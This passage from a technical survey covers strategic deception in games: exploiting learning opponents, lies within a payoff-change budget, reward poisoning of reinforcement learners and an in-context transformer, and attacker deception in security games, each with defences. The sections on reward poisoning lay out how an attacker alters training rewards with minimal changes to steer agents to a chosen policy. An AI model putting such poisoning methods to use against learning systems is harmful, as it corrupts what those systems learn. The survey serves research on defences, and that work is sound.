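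A slightly lower floor has much the same effect. Jeary and Turrini guarantee only the worst case of the player's starting strategy, which need not be an exact equilibrium strategy. Suppose the player in the running game starts by playing U 45% of the time, which guarantees 0.45. Against L it earns 0.55, so the allowance, now measured from 0.45, grows to 0.1. This lets it play U 35% of the time in the second round and 15% in the third. If the opponent keeps playing L, the player can play D in every round from the fourth onwards and earn 1 each time. In exchange, its worst-case average falls from 0.5 to 0.45 per round.

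### Teaching a false model

An opponent that knows the player learns from its behaviour can act misleadingly at first. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that existing methods for exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to deceptive adversaries and modelling errors.

An uninformed player in the running game might best-respond to whichever column has been more common so far and toss a coin when the counts are level. The informed player can exploit this by alternating between R and L. It plays R when the counts are level and gets 0. This puts R ahead, so the uninformed player chooses U in the next round, and the informed player gets 5 by playing L. The informed player averages 2.5 per round, whereas it would soon get only 1 per round if it always played L. The uninformed player averages 1/4, half its security value, even though it hasn't relied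 on anything it was told.

The uninformed player can limit the damage by staying close to the coin toss. If it moves only *d* away, in whichever direction its counts suggest, it loses an average of *d*/2 per round to alternation. A smaller deviation also makes deception less attractive. The informed player gets 0 from R and 3 + 4*d* from the L that follows, an average of 1.5 + 2*d*, while playing L throughout would soon bring it 3 − 4*d* per round. Deception is therefore better only if *d* is above 1/4. Below that, the uninformed player can learn openly from behaviour, because this informed player does best by behaving naturally. However, the threshold depends on the payoffs and the learning rule, so a player who doesn't know the informed player's rewards can't calculate it.

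### Detecting behaviour that no model explains

A deceived player may notice that something is wrong without understanding the deception. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives this ability to simulated players who reason about each other to a limited depth. A level-0 player assumes that its opponent follows a simple rule without modelling anyone, and a level-1 player models its opponent as level 0. A level-0 player has no model of a level-1 opponent, so it always explains that opponent's behaviour as something simpler.

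Their main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing. The level-0 receiver thinks the sender either makes random offers or starts low and raises its offers after rejections. Rejecting a random sender's offer doesn't affect later offers, so the receiver accepts anything from a sender it believes to be random.

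A level-1 sender exploits the receiver's attempt to infer its type from its offers by opening with a fairly generous one. Simple self-interested senders rarely do that, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver's beliefs don't change, because a random sender is just as likely to make a string of low offers as any other string. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's preferences.

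Alon and colleagues add two tests, which the receiver applies to every type of opponent it can imagine.

The first test is whether the actions look typical of that type. If a type's choices don't depend on what happened before, the receiver compares the observed frequencies with the predicted ones and allows a relative error of *δ*. Otherwise it simulates many sequences of actions for that type, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A sender who keeps repeating the same low offer produces a sequence that compresses too well to be random.

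The second test compares the receiver's total reward with the totals in simulated games against that type. A parameter *ω* sets how close the real total must be to the middle of the simulated range. The test catches many deceivers who pass the first one, because deception is worthwhile only if it eventually leaves the victim with less than it expected.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no types remain, the receiver concludes that it faces an opponent it can't model and switches to a fallback policy. This policy is to reject every further offer in the ultimatum game and to play maximin in zero-sum games.

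Alon and colleagues let the sender know how the tests work. The sender still poses as random, but it has to vary its offers and pay the receiver enough to keep the total plausible. With *δ* = 0.1 and *ω* = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But some settings cut the receiver's own reward by more than half, because the alarm ended the game early. Strict settings also mistook random senders for deceivers, so the receiver gave up money when no one was deceiving it.

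The zero-sum test uses two payoff tables, and chance selects one at the start. Each entry is the amount the row player wins from the column player.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First table, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **First table, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Second table, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Second table, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player who does not model its opponent chooses Top in the first table and Bottom in the second. A level-0 column player infers the table from this choice and picks the column where it loses nothing. A level-1 row player exploits this by opening with Bottom in the first table. The level-0 column player then believes it is in the second table, chooses L and loses 4. But a level-2 column player anticipates the deception and answers Bottom with R, winning 2 per round.

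Here Alon and colleagues give the alarm to the informed level-1 row player. It notices that the column player's choices don't fit a level-0 opponent and falls back on maximin, which means playing Top in the first table. The level-2 column player replies with M, and both get 0. The fallback can therefore stop a deceiver from being out-deceived, but an uninformed column player would get less from it, because any mixture of columns loses at least 2 per round in the worst case over both tables.

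In the running game, the maximin fallback wouldn't deter the informed player. It gets 3 per round from a coin toss and 1 from honest play, so it gains by setting off the alarm. The threat to reject all offers works in the ultimatum game because it hurts the sender. The uninformed player could hold the informed player to 1 by always playing D, but it can't tell that this is the right threat without knowing the informed player's rewards.

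### Checking the reply instead of the model

Li and Huang's method, published in July 2026, gives the strongest recent result on learning from an opponent who may be setting a trap. The method checks the reply itself before the player uses it. A false model taught by the opponent can then affect how much the player wins, but not how much it can lose.

In Leduc hold'em, their player starts with an equilibrium strategy and sorts the opponent's actions into 12 groups of similar situations. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when a confidence interval puts it more than 0.1 from its equilibrium value. The intervals remain valid however often the player checks them, and under the method's statistical assumptions the chance of any false discovery during a match is at most 5%. The player then builds a cautious model with only the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence, and computes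 restricted responses to it for several values of *p*.

Before using a reply, the player calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it. If that is more than a preset limit, here 0.15 chips per hand, the player discards the reply and keeps one that passed. This calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so the limit holds even against an opponent who knows the player's strategy. The calculation takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute a reply.

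Li and Huang tested the budget against an opponent that showed an obvious weakness until the player began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. The player lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it. Against an opponent that best-responded from the start, the player's expected loss never exceeded 0.0633 chips on any hand, while the version without a budget lost 1.79 on average. Across three small games, all 36,000 hands they checked stayed within the calculated bounds.

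The profits are less impressive. Over 800-hand matches against 24 flawed opponents, the player eventually gained 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play. Li and Huang emphasise that this is 6.2 times the gain of a rival method that plays a full best response only after profit is proven. But a player who knew each opponent's strategy exactly would have gained 1.169, so the method captured about 18% of what was available. A restricted response with *p* fixed at 1/2 gained 0.193 and also happened to stay within the budget. The check matters more for riskier responses. Playing a full best response to the same model half the time gained 0.227, but exposed the player to losses of up to 2.04 per hand.

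The main obstacle was learning about the opponent quickly enough. Some opponents made small errors everywhere instead of a few large ones. Confirming one such error can take about a thousand observations of similar situations, and 800 hands provide only tens of them. The player found something to exploit in one of 12 such opponents after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, it gained nothing from three opponents with large but rare errors, although a best response would have won at least 1.3 chips per hand from each.

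Poker players also hide much of their behaviour, since they don't show their cards when they fold. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much of this hidden behaviour a player can observe without dropping below its guaranteed payoff. In the running game, the uninformed player sees every column the informed player chooses, and would recognise within a few rounds that it always plays L. With Li and Huang's budget of 0.15, the uninformed player could then earn 0.65 per round instead of 0.5, but the informed player would still get 2.4.

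## When the player's own rewards may be false

A player who doubts reports about its opponent's rewards can ignore them and work from its own. If it doubts its own reported rewards too, it can't compare the worst cases of its strategies unless it has some idea of how far those rewards may be from the true ones.

### A payoff table altered within a known budget

In Gould and Vamvoudakis's altered-matrix model, a defender misleads a network intruder about which servers are worth attacking. Earlier models let the defender add honeypots, worthless decoys that look like real servers. This model also lets the defender disguise the value of real servers. The intruder is the uninformed player and picks a column, while the defender is the informed player and picks a row, the reverse of the running game. The defender pays the intruder the amount in the chosen cell.

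Before the players choose, the informed player announces a payoff matrix *G*′, but the true matrix *G* determines the payoffs. The sizes of the changes from *G* to *G*′ in each column may add up to at most Δ, a budget that both players know. The budget represents how much the uninformed player already knows about the game, since it would notice a larger change.

Suppose that this is the true matrix:

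| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

The uninformed player can secure 1/2 by choosing each column half the time. Suppose the informed player falsely announces that the bottom-right entry is 1/2. If the uninformed player chooses Right with probability *r*, it expects 1 − *r* against Top and *r*/2 against Bottom. These are equal at *r* = 2/3, so it chooses Left a third of the time and believes this secures 1/3. The informed player then plays Top, and the uninformed player receives 1/3 on average instead of 1/2.

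### Why suspicion changes nothing

An uninformed player who knows the budget could try to allow for the deception by choosing the strategy with the best worst case over every true matrix that the informed player might have turned into *G*′. Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that this player chooses exactly the same strategies as one who believes the announcement.

Let *G*(*i*, *x*) be the average payoff of the uninformed player's strategy *x* against row *i* in the true matrix, and let *G*′(*i*, *x*) be the same average in the announced one. The budget prevents any entry from being wrong by more than Δ, so

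*G*(*i*, *x*) ≥ *G*′(*i*, *x*) − Δ.

The two sides can be equal, because the informed player may have used the whole budget of every column to overstate row *i*. The worst true payoff in that row is therefore exactly *G*′(*i*, *x*) − Δ. Mixing rows doesn't help the informed player, so the suspicious player maximises

(min over *i* of *G*′(*i*, *x*)) − Δ,

while the trusting player maximises the same expression without the Δ. Subtracting a constant from the score of every strategy doesn't change which strategy is best. (Gould and Vamvoudakis derive the Δ from a rule about matrix norms that isn't true of all matrices, but it gives the right answer for the ones in their proof.)

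The proof involves only the uninformed player's payoffs, so the result also applies to a maximin player in a general-sum game. Gould and Vamvoudakis seem to go too far in inferring that no announcement gives the victim any actionable insight into the true payoffs. If Δ is 0.01, the announced matrix is almost as useful as the true one, and even the most suspicious player should act on it. Suspicion lowers the payoff the player can count on from the value of the announced matrix to that value minus Δ.

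### A limit on the loss

The budget also limits how much the lie can cost. Let *v*(*G*) and *v*(*G*′) be the security values of the uninformed player in the two matrices. The player's true maximin strategy secures *v*(*G*) in *G*, so it secures at least *v*(*G*) − Δ in *G*′. The strategy that the player actually chooses is the best one for *G*′, so

*v*(*G*′) ≥ *v*(*G*) − Δ.

The chosen strategy can lose at most another Δ in the true matrix compared with the announced one. The player therefore gets at least *v*(*G*) − 2Δ, a loss of at most twice the budget.

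The lie in the example requires a budget of Δ = 1/2, so the bound of 2Δ allows a loss of 1, but the player loses only 1/6. Other games come much closer to the bound. Suppose the informed player has only one row, with true payoffs of 1 for Left and 0 for Right. With a budget of 0.51, the informed player can announce 0.49 for Left and 0.51 for Right. The uninformed player then chooses Right and gets 0 instead of 1. This loss is almost 2Δ because the informed player uses the full budget both to understate Left and to overstate Right.

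### Choosing the best lie

An informed player who makes no assumption about how the uninformed player will behave gains nothing from lying. The uninformed player might choose a true maximin strategy by chance, so the informed player's best guarantee is the value of the true game. To do better, the informed player has to predict what its opponent will do. By the theorem, it can make the same prediction whether the opponent is trusting or suspicious.

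The prediction leads to a two-level problem, in which the informed player chooses a lie and a row, but the uninformed player's strategy must be maximin for the announced matrix. Gould and Vamvoudakis use duality to reduce this to one level. If the uninformed player's strategy secures *v* in the announced matrix, and some strategy for the rows holds the uninformed player to *v*, then no strategy can secure more, so the uninformed player's strategy is maximin. The program searches for both strategies along with the lie. It isn't linear, because it now multiplies unknown changes in the matrix by unknown probabilities. Solving it exactly requires branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the problem into smaller cases and can take exponentially long.

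Their faster method considers only lies that make the game look as valuable to the uninformed player as the budget allows. Any strategy that secures this highest possible value must be a maximin strategy for the announced matrix, so the method doesn't have to check that separately. It can also make the same changes in every column. The probabilities of the columns add up to 1, so the effect of these changes doesn't depend on the player's strategy, and the troublesome products disappear. A binary search finds the highest value, and linear programs then find the lie and the strategy that cost the uninformed player most. (As printed, the algorithm does this properly only for the informed player's first row, because it doesn't reset the search before trying the others.)

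In the example, with a budget of 1/2, the fast method adds 1/2 to both entries in the top row. The uninformed player then thinks Top gives it high rewards and mostly guards against Bottom, so the informed player plays Top. The table compares this lie with others.

| Announced top row | Announced bottom row | Chance of Right | Payoff the player believes it has secured | True payoff against Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
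| 1, 0 (the truth) | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | anything from 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | anything from 1/2 to 0 |

The last row shows why ties between maximin strategies matter. If the announced top row is 1/2 in both columns, any strategy that chooses Right at least half the time is a maximin strategy. The exact method assumes that the uninformed player picks whichever of these suits the deceiver best, so it predicts that this player always chooses Right and gets 0. But choosing the columns equally often is just as rational given the same announcement, and a player who does so loses nothing.

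Gould and Vamvoudakis defend the assumption as standard in games where one side moves first, and note that an optimal lie may not exist under the opposite assumption. In this example, a slightly larger budget makes the assumption unnecessary. With a budget of 0.51, the informed player can announce 0.49 and 0.51 in the top row. This makes Right look better whichever row the informed player plays, so the uninformed player always chooses it and gets 0.

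They tested both methods on 100 random games with five actions a side. The deceiver's average gain over honest play rose with the budget, and the exact method consistently gained more than the fast one, but its running time rose quickly with the size of the game. For the fast method, they calculated the gain guaranteed even if the uninformed player chooses the strategy least favourable to the deceiver from those it might use. This was lower than the predicted gain, and they found the correction particularly valuable for small budgets. The tests show that the lies work against opponents who behave as the model assumes, but it is hard to judge how serious the losses are because the paper doesn't give the range of the random payoffs.

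### When some rewards are more doubtful than others

The equivalence between trusting and suspicious players depends on how the budget distributes doubt across the matrix entries. Suppose the informed player announces the true matrix from the example, and the uninformed player is sure of every entry except the bottom-right one, which they think might be 1/2.

A player who believes the announcement chooses the columns equally often. This guarantees only 1/4, because the informed player could choose Bottom. A player who allows that the announcement may be false chooses Right two thirds of the time and guarantees 1/3.

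| | Bottom-right entry is 1 | Bottom-right entry is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Believe the announcement** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Allow for the doubt** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suspicion now matters, but it can also lower the less-informed player's reward. If the informed player always gives the best reply, believing the announcement gives the less-informed player a higher average reward whenever the announcement is true more than a third of the time. The strategy that protects the less-informed player here is the one the lie led them to choose in the first example, where it lowered their reward by 1/6.

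The player's best choice also depends on whether the budget limits changes to each column separately or to both columns together. Suppose again that the informed player has a single row, and that it announces 0.6 for Left and 0.5 for Right. If each column has its own budget of 0.3, both announced payoffs could be 0.3 too high, and the player should choose Left, which secures 0.3. If the columns share a budget of 0.3, the informed player can't overstate both by the full amount. Choosing each column half the time then secures 0.4, because the announced average is 0.55 and the lie can raise it by at most 0.15. A trusting player would still choose Left, which secures only 0.3.

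McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove in *Roping in Uncertainty* that planning for the worst possible rewards is equivalent to accepting the reported rewards and subtracting a penalty that depends on the strategies and the set of possible errors. This general result explains all of these cases. With a separate budget for each column, the worst penalty is Δ whatever the uninformed player does, so it doesn't affect the player's choice. With a shared budget, the worst penalty is Δ times the probability of the player's most likely column, so the player spreads its choices across columns.

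They also show that finding an equilibrium when both players reason this way can be as hard as in general-sum games, even if the reported game is zero-sum and lasts only one step. For zero-sum games, it becomes easy if the penalty separates into one part for each player. A single maximin player in these examples can still find its strategy with a linear program.

Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, study games in which all players are uncertain about their own payoffs and assume the worst case. Their play is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game without uncertainty, in which no player could gain more than some amount *ε* by changing strategy alone. They interpret *ε* as the opportunity cost of uncertainty. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, play approaches an ordinary equilibrium smoothly as the uncertainty shrinks. In one of their models,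 two identical firms have a single equilibrium without uncertainty, in which they produce equal amounts. But adding enough uncertainty of a simple form creates several equilibria, including some in which the firms produce different amounts.

### Rewards learned from altered data

Learning systems often have to estimate their rewards from data, so someone who can alter the data can give them a false payoff table. Researchers call this reward poisoning. The attacker may be an outsider who never plays the game.

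Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, study two agents who learn a zero-sum game from a record of past actions and rewards. An attacker wants them to conclude that a particular pair of pure strategies is the only equilibrium, while changing the recorded rewards as little as possible. In a one-step zero-sum game, a pair of actions is the only equilibrium exactly when each agent would do worse by changing only its own action. A linear program can therefore find the smallest change to the rewards that achieves the attacker's goal. Wu and colleagues extend this method to Markov games.

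Their simplest example is rock-paper-scissors. The record contains five rounds, covering every combination in which at least one agent plays rock, and the attacker wants both agents always to play rock. It needs to change only the two rounds in which paper beats rock, turning each win of 1 into a loss of 0.01. The total change is 2.02, about half that of a cruder attack that pushes the rewards to their limits. An agent that learns from the altered record will always play rock, so an opponent who knows the real rules can win every round with paper. The agent then gets −1 per round, although its true security value is 0.

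Allowing for statistical error doesn't necessarily protect the agents. Many learning methods consider a range of plausible rewards around each estimate, and the attacker must then make its chosen pair the only equilibrium throughout those ranges. Wu and colleagues prove that this is possible if the data cover the relevant actions and each reward is uncertain by at most

(*b* − *ι*)/(4*H*),

where rewards lie between −*b* and *b*, *H* is the number of steps and *ι* is the margin by which deviations must lose. For a one-step game with *b* = 1 and *ι* = 0.01, the limit is just under 0.25. The ranges typically shrink as the agents collect more data, whether or not someone has altered the rewards, so a large poisoned record can make them confidently wrong.

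The attack cost does rise with more data. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the average cost rose from 1.06 for the smallest datasets to 99.47 for datasets a hundred times as large. Wu and colleagues also note that an attacker generally can't make a mixed strategy the only equilibrium, because tiny changes in the rewards change the probabilities. So an attacker who has to work through uncertain estimates can't steer an agent to an exact mixture, whereas the deceiver of Gould and Vamvoudakis can.

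Some learning problems resist poisoning because of the structure of their rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a single learner whose rewards are a linear function of known features. Suppose a seller believes that profit changes linearly with price and can charge a low, medium or high price, with the medium price halfway between the other two. No set of rewards that fits this belief can make the medium price strictly the best, because its profit is always the average of the other two.

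Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that an optimisation program can test whether some permissible rewards make the attacker's target strictly best without changing the rewards for following it. If so, the attacker alters rewards only when the learner deviates from the target. A learner that improves with experience deviates less and less often, so the average alteration per episode falls towards zero. If no such rewards exist, an attack that alters rewards this little fails against at least one standard learning method, even though that method has no special defence. They also found the test informative in more complex environments that they approximated with linear ones, although the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the original environments.

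### Working backwards from the attack

The suspicious player in Gould and Vamvoudakis considers every matrix within the budget, including many that a sensible attacker would never have changed into the announced one. A player who knows how the attacker chooses its changes can rule some of these out.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) builds a maximin defence on this idea. The agent acts alone in an environment and sees only the poisoned rewards. It assumes that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that puts its target policy ahead of every other pure policy by at least a fixed margin. Such an attacker has no reason to push an alternative further behind than the margin requires. An alternative that trails by exactly the margin may therefore have been better before the attack, while a larger gap is no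 evidence of tampering.

Suppose an agent chooses once between A, B and C, and the poisoned rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.2. If the attacker's margin is 0.1, the agent can suspect that the attacker raised A and lowered B. The smallest change moves both by the same amount, *α*, so the true rewards would be 1 − *α* for A and 0.9 + *α* for B. A trusting agent chooses A and may lose any amount, depending on *α*. An agent that tosses a coin between A and B gets 0.95 on average whatever *α* is, which is the highest average it can guarantee.

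The general defence has a similar property. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the agent's true expected reward is at least as high as the poisoned rewards indicate for the policy it chooses. In a small example with four states, the policy that the attacker wanted had a true score of −0.42, the defence scored 0.03, and the best policy scored 0.34. (The caption assigns the −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but its comparison with the defence makes sense only if it is the true score.)

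The agent needs to know only an upper limit on the margin, not its exact value. If the limit is too low, the defence gives no protection and the agent adopts the attacker's target. If the rewards are genuine and the limit is too high, the agent may give up the best policy. In the example with three actions, it would toss a coin and get 0.95 instead of 1. An attacker who knows the limit can defeat the defence by using a larger margin, although this requires a larger change to the rewards. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence, because it hides which alternatives were exactly at the margin.

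An agent can also learn from examples how attackers behave. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, start with a transformer (a type of neural network) that chooses actions based on the actions and rewards it has seen so far in a task. They train it alongside a population of attackers. The attackers learn to alter the rewards so that the transformer does badly, while it learns to identify the best action from the altered rewards.

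In the paper's main test, the agent chose among five options in each of 500 rounds, and an attacker could alter the reward the agent saw in 40% of the rounds on average. Regret is the total true reward the agent lost by not always choosing the best option. Against attackers trained to defeat it, the agent had a regret of about 24. The same network without training against attackers had a regret of about 64, and standard methods, including two designed to tolerate corrupted rewards, had regrets between 86 and 106.

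Part of the agent's advantage comes from prior information about the kind of task, which lets it discount rewards that would be implausible in such a task. But the training hurts performance when nobody tampers with the rewards. In that case, the agent's regret was 13, compared with 8.7 for Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each option according to the probability that it is best.

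The protection also depends on the attackers used in training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues tested the agent against attackers that could adapt to its earlier choices, its regret rose to about 88, close to the standard methods' 85 to 94. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37 but raised the regret on clean rewards to about 21. Training also requires uncorrupted tasks and a reliable source of good actions for them, so the method can't help a player who has never had trustworthy information about its rewards.

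## Whether deceivers want their opponents to play maximin

In the games so far, a liar gained by leading its opponent away from the strategy that would have guaranteed it the most. Research on how to place guards has found cases where the attacker's best lie instead makes the defender play its maximin strategy. In those cases, a defender who distrusts all reported rewards and plays maximin is already doing what the attacker wants.

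### Guards, targets and a lie

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to protecting each one with a certain probability. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then picks a target without knowing where the guards will be that day. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) mentions scheduling systems based on such models at Los Angeles airport and the Federal Air Marshal Service. Payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether a guard is there. The defender always prefers that a guard is there, and the attacker always prefers that no guard is.

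The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender chooses the probabilities that are best for it, knowing that the attacker will then choose its own best target. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one the defender likes most. Theorists justify this assumption by noting that the defender can make the attacker prefer that target by guarding it very slightly less.

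The defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to find this equilibrium. If it doesn't know them, it can try different probabilities and learn from the attacker's choices. The defender is then the uninformed player, and the attacker can mislead it by choosing as if its own payoffs were different.

Gan and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and a failed one is worth 0. A defender who knows this guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects 3/4 from either target and picks A, so the defender loses 1/4 on average.

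Suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that both targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker picks A and gets 3/2, while the defender loses 1/2.

| | Defender gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender learns the true payoffs** | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| **Defender believes the lie** | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| **Defender ignores the attacker's behaviour and plays maximin** | −1/2 | 3/2 |

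The last two rows are the same because the attacker's pretended payoffs make the game look zero-sum, and the best commitment in a zero-sum game is the maximin strategy. The defender could have worked out this strategy without watching the attacker. The attacker's security value is 3/4, so the attacker exploits the defender in sense (c), although the defender still gets its own security value.

### Why the best lie leads to maximin

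Gan and colleagues prove that one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to play maximin, whatever the attacker really wants. They assume that the attacker can imitate any payoffs under which a successful attack is better than a failed one, and that it keeps acting on the pretended payoffs. They count only what the players get after the learning ends.

The attacker wants the target it attacks to have as little protection as possible. Let *v* be the defender's security value. If a lie left that target so poorly protected that the defender expected less than *v*, the defender would commit to its maximin strategy instead, which secures *v* whichever target is attacked. So a lie can't reduce the attacked target's protection below the level at which the defender gets *v*. The maximin strategy reduces every target's protection to this level at once, except for targets where the defender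 would get more than *v* even without a guard, which it can leave unguarded. If the defender plays maximin, the attacker can therefore choose its favourite target, which will be as poorly protected as any lie could have made it.

A second theorem shows that if the maximin strategy guards every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, every optimal lie leads the defender to play that strategy. One optimal lie is to pose as an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's, so the result holds even if the defender can rule out many other kinds of attacker, as long as it still considers this one possible.

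The defender can't detect the lie from the attacker's later behaviour. In the example, an attacker who valued both targets equally would be indifferent between them, so an attack on A fits the pretence. The real attacker prefers A, so it loses nothing by keeping up the pretence for as long as the game lasts. It may have to make some choices that lower its payoff while the defender is learning, but Gan and colleagues expect the learning phase to be short compared with what follows.

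Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, prove the same main result independently. Their example has one guard and three targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard present (defender, attacker)** | 1, −3 | 3, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **No guard (defender, attacker)** | −3, 2 | −2, 1 | 0, 1 |

The defender guards each target a third of the time against an honest attacker. The attacker picks target 3, and each side gets 1/3. Under maximin, the defender guards target 1 two thirds of the time, target 2 one third of the time and target 3 never, because the defender loses nothing even if an attack there succeeds. The attacker's best lie leads the defender to play this strategy and raises the attacker's payoff to 1.

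The defender gets 0, more than its security value of −1/3 but less than it would get from an honest attacker. Posing as an opponent with opposed interests isn't enough, because such an attacker would never pick target 3, so the liar also has to overstate the value of target 3 slightly. Nguyen and Xu note that the liar can't do even better by making the defender abandon target 1, which is worth 2 to it, because the defender would gain by moving some protection back.

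In these models, believing a consistent liar never leaves the defender worse off than maximin, and believing an honest attacker can leave it better off. But the attacker might stop acting consistently with its lie. In the example with two targets, it could pretend that A is almost worthless, so that the defender nearly always guards B, and then attack A once. The attacker would gain almost 3 and the defender would lose almost 1. Maximin protects the defender against this. Gan and colleagues exclude such attacks because they would reveal the deception and complicate later interaction.

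An attacker can also change type repeatedly. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) describes a planned sequence of attacker types that keeps misleading a defender who relies on past frequencies. The defender's total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Committing to a rule for reports

A defender who always plays the best reply to what it has learned is easy to deceive. It can instead commit in advance to a policy that fixes its response to each type of attacker it might appear to face. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) uses such commitments in Stackelberg games generally, and Gan and colleagues apply them to security games. They treat the learning phase as the attacker reporting its type, meaning its full set of payoffs.

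Suppose whenever the defender learns that it should guard A and B half the time each, it guards B only 49% of the time. An attacker who claims to value both targets equally must pick B to act consistently with that claim. It gets 0.51, less than the 3/4 it would get by being honest.

Gan and colleagues suggest taking one percentage point off B's protection whatever the defender learns. This stops the attacker from posing as an opponent with opposed interests, but it allows a worse lie. If the attacker pretends that A is worth 99, the defender calculates that it should guard A 99% of the time and B 1%, then takes the point off B and leaves it unguarded. The attacker chooses B, which is consistent with its pretence, and gets 1, while the defender loses 1, twice as much as before.

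The change works if the defender makes it only where needed. If the attacker's true value for A can only be 3 or 1, the defender can guard A three quarters of the time when the attacker appears to value it at 3 and use the 50% and 49% split otherwise. Neither type then gains by imitating the other. The defender loses 1/4 against the first type and 0.51 against the second, almost what it would lose if it knew the attacker's type.

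To find good rules in larger games, the defender needs a way to compare them. Worst-case payoff doesn't work because, by that measure, no rule beats the naive one of believing every report. Against an attacker whose true interests are exactly opposed to the defender's, no rule can get the defender more than its security value, and the naive rule already guarantees that.

Gan and colleagues instead measure a rule's efficiency. They first shift the payoffs so that none is negative. Then, for each attacker type, they divide the defender's payoff when the attacker chooses its best report by the defender's payoff when the attacker is honest. The efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. In the example, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs gives the naive rule an efficiency of (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3, and the improved rule 0.98. Adding 10 instead would raise the naive rule's efficiency to 0.97, so the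 measure is better for comparing rules within one game than for judging how serious a loss is.

If there is a finite list of possible types, an algorithm can find the most efficient rule in polynomial time. It tests whether some efficiency *ξ* is achievable as follows:

1. It works out what the defender would get from each type if the attacker were honest, and sorts the types from highest to lowest.
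2. It goes down the list and gives each type the lightest protection that still leaves the defender with a share *ξ* of its honest payoff and doesn't tempt any type higher on the list to imitate this one.
3. It checks whether the resulting rule achieves *ξ*. If not, no rule does.

The algorithm can ignore attackers who imitate a type higher on the list, because the defender then gets at least a share *ξ* of a larger amount. A binary search finds the highest achievable *ξ*. Under the resulting rule, no attacker gains by lying. With 5,000 types and 500 targets, the calculation took about eight minutes, not counting the time to find the honest equilibria. In general Stackelberg games, where payoffs needn't have the structure of a security game, Gan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete.

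They also propose a simpler method for cases where the defender can't list the types. The defender keeps the probabilities it has learned but steers the attacker towards a random choice among the targets that should be equally attractive to it, favouring those where an attack would hurt the defender less. An honest attacker doesn't mind which of these targets it attacks, but a liar does. In the example, an attacker who claims to value A and B equally attacks each half the time and gets 1 on average instead of 3/2. That is still more than the 3/4 it would get by being honest, so the method reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

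Gan and colleagues tested the rules on random games, typically with 100 attacker types and 50 targets. When they drew all the types at random, ignoring manipulation reduced the defender's payoff very little. When they always included a type whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, ignoring manipulation did much worse than the optimal rule, and the randomised method usually fell in between. The optimal rule sometimes recovered almost all of what the defender would get against an honest attacker. So the danger depends on whether the attacker can convincingly pose as that opposed type, which seems easy for a terrorist but harder for a poacher who is known to want ivory.

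The defender can also stay with maximin but consider fewer possibilities. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, study a defender who knows the attackers' payoffs but not how accurately they choose. Most attackers follow quantal response, a model of fallible choice in which the probability of picking a target is proportional to

exp(*λ* × expected payoff).

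When *λ* = 0 the choice is random, and it approaches a best response as *λ* grows. The defender estimates *λ* from past attacks, some of which come from a clever attacker who wants to distort the estimate.

Butler and colleagues show that the distorted estimate never decreases as the true *λ* increases. The true values that could have led to a given estimate therefore form an interval, and a binary search finds its ends. The defender then plays maximin against that interval. In their experiments, the defender earned significantly more and the deceiver less than when the defender trusted its estimate. The method assumes that the deceiver expects a naive defender, so a deceiver who anticipates the correction might distort the estimate differently.

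### When the defender does the deceiving

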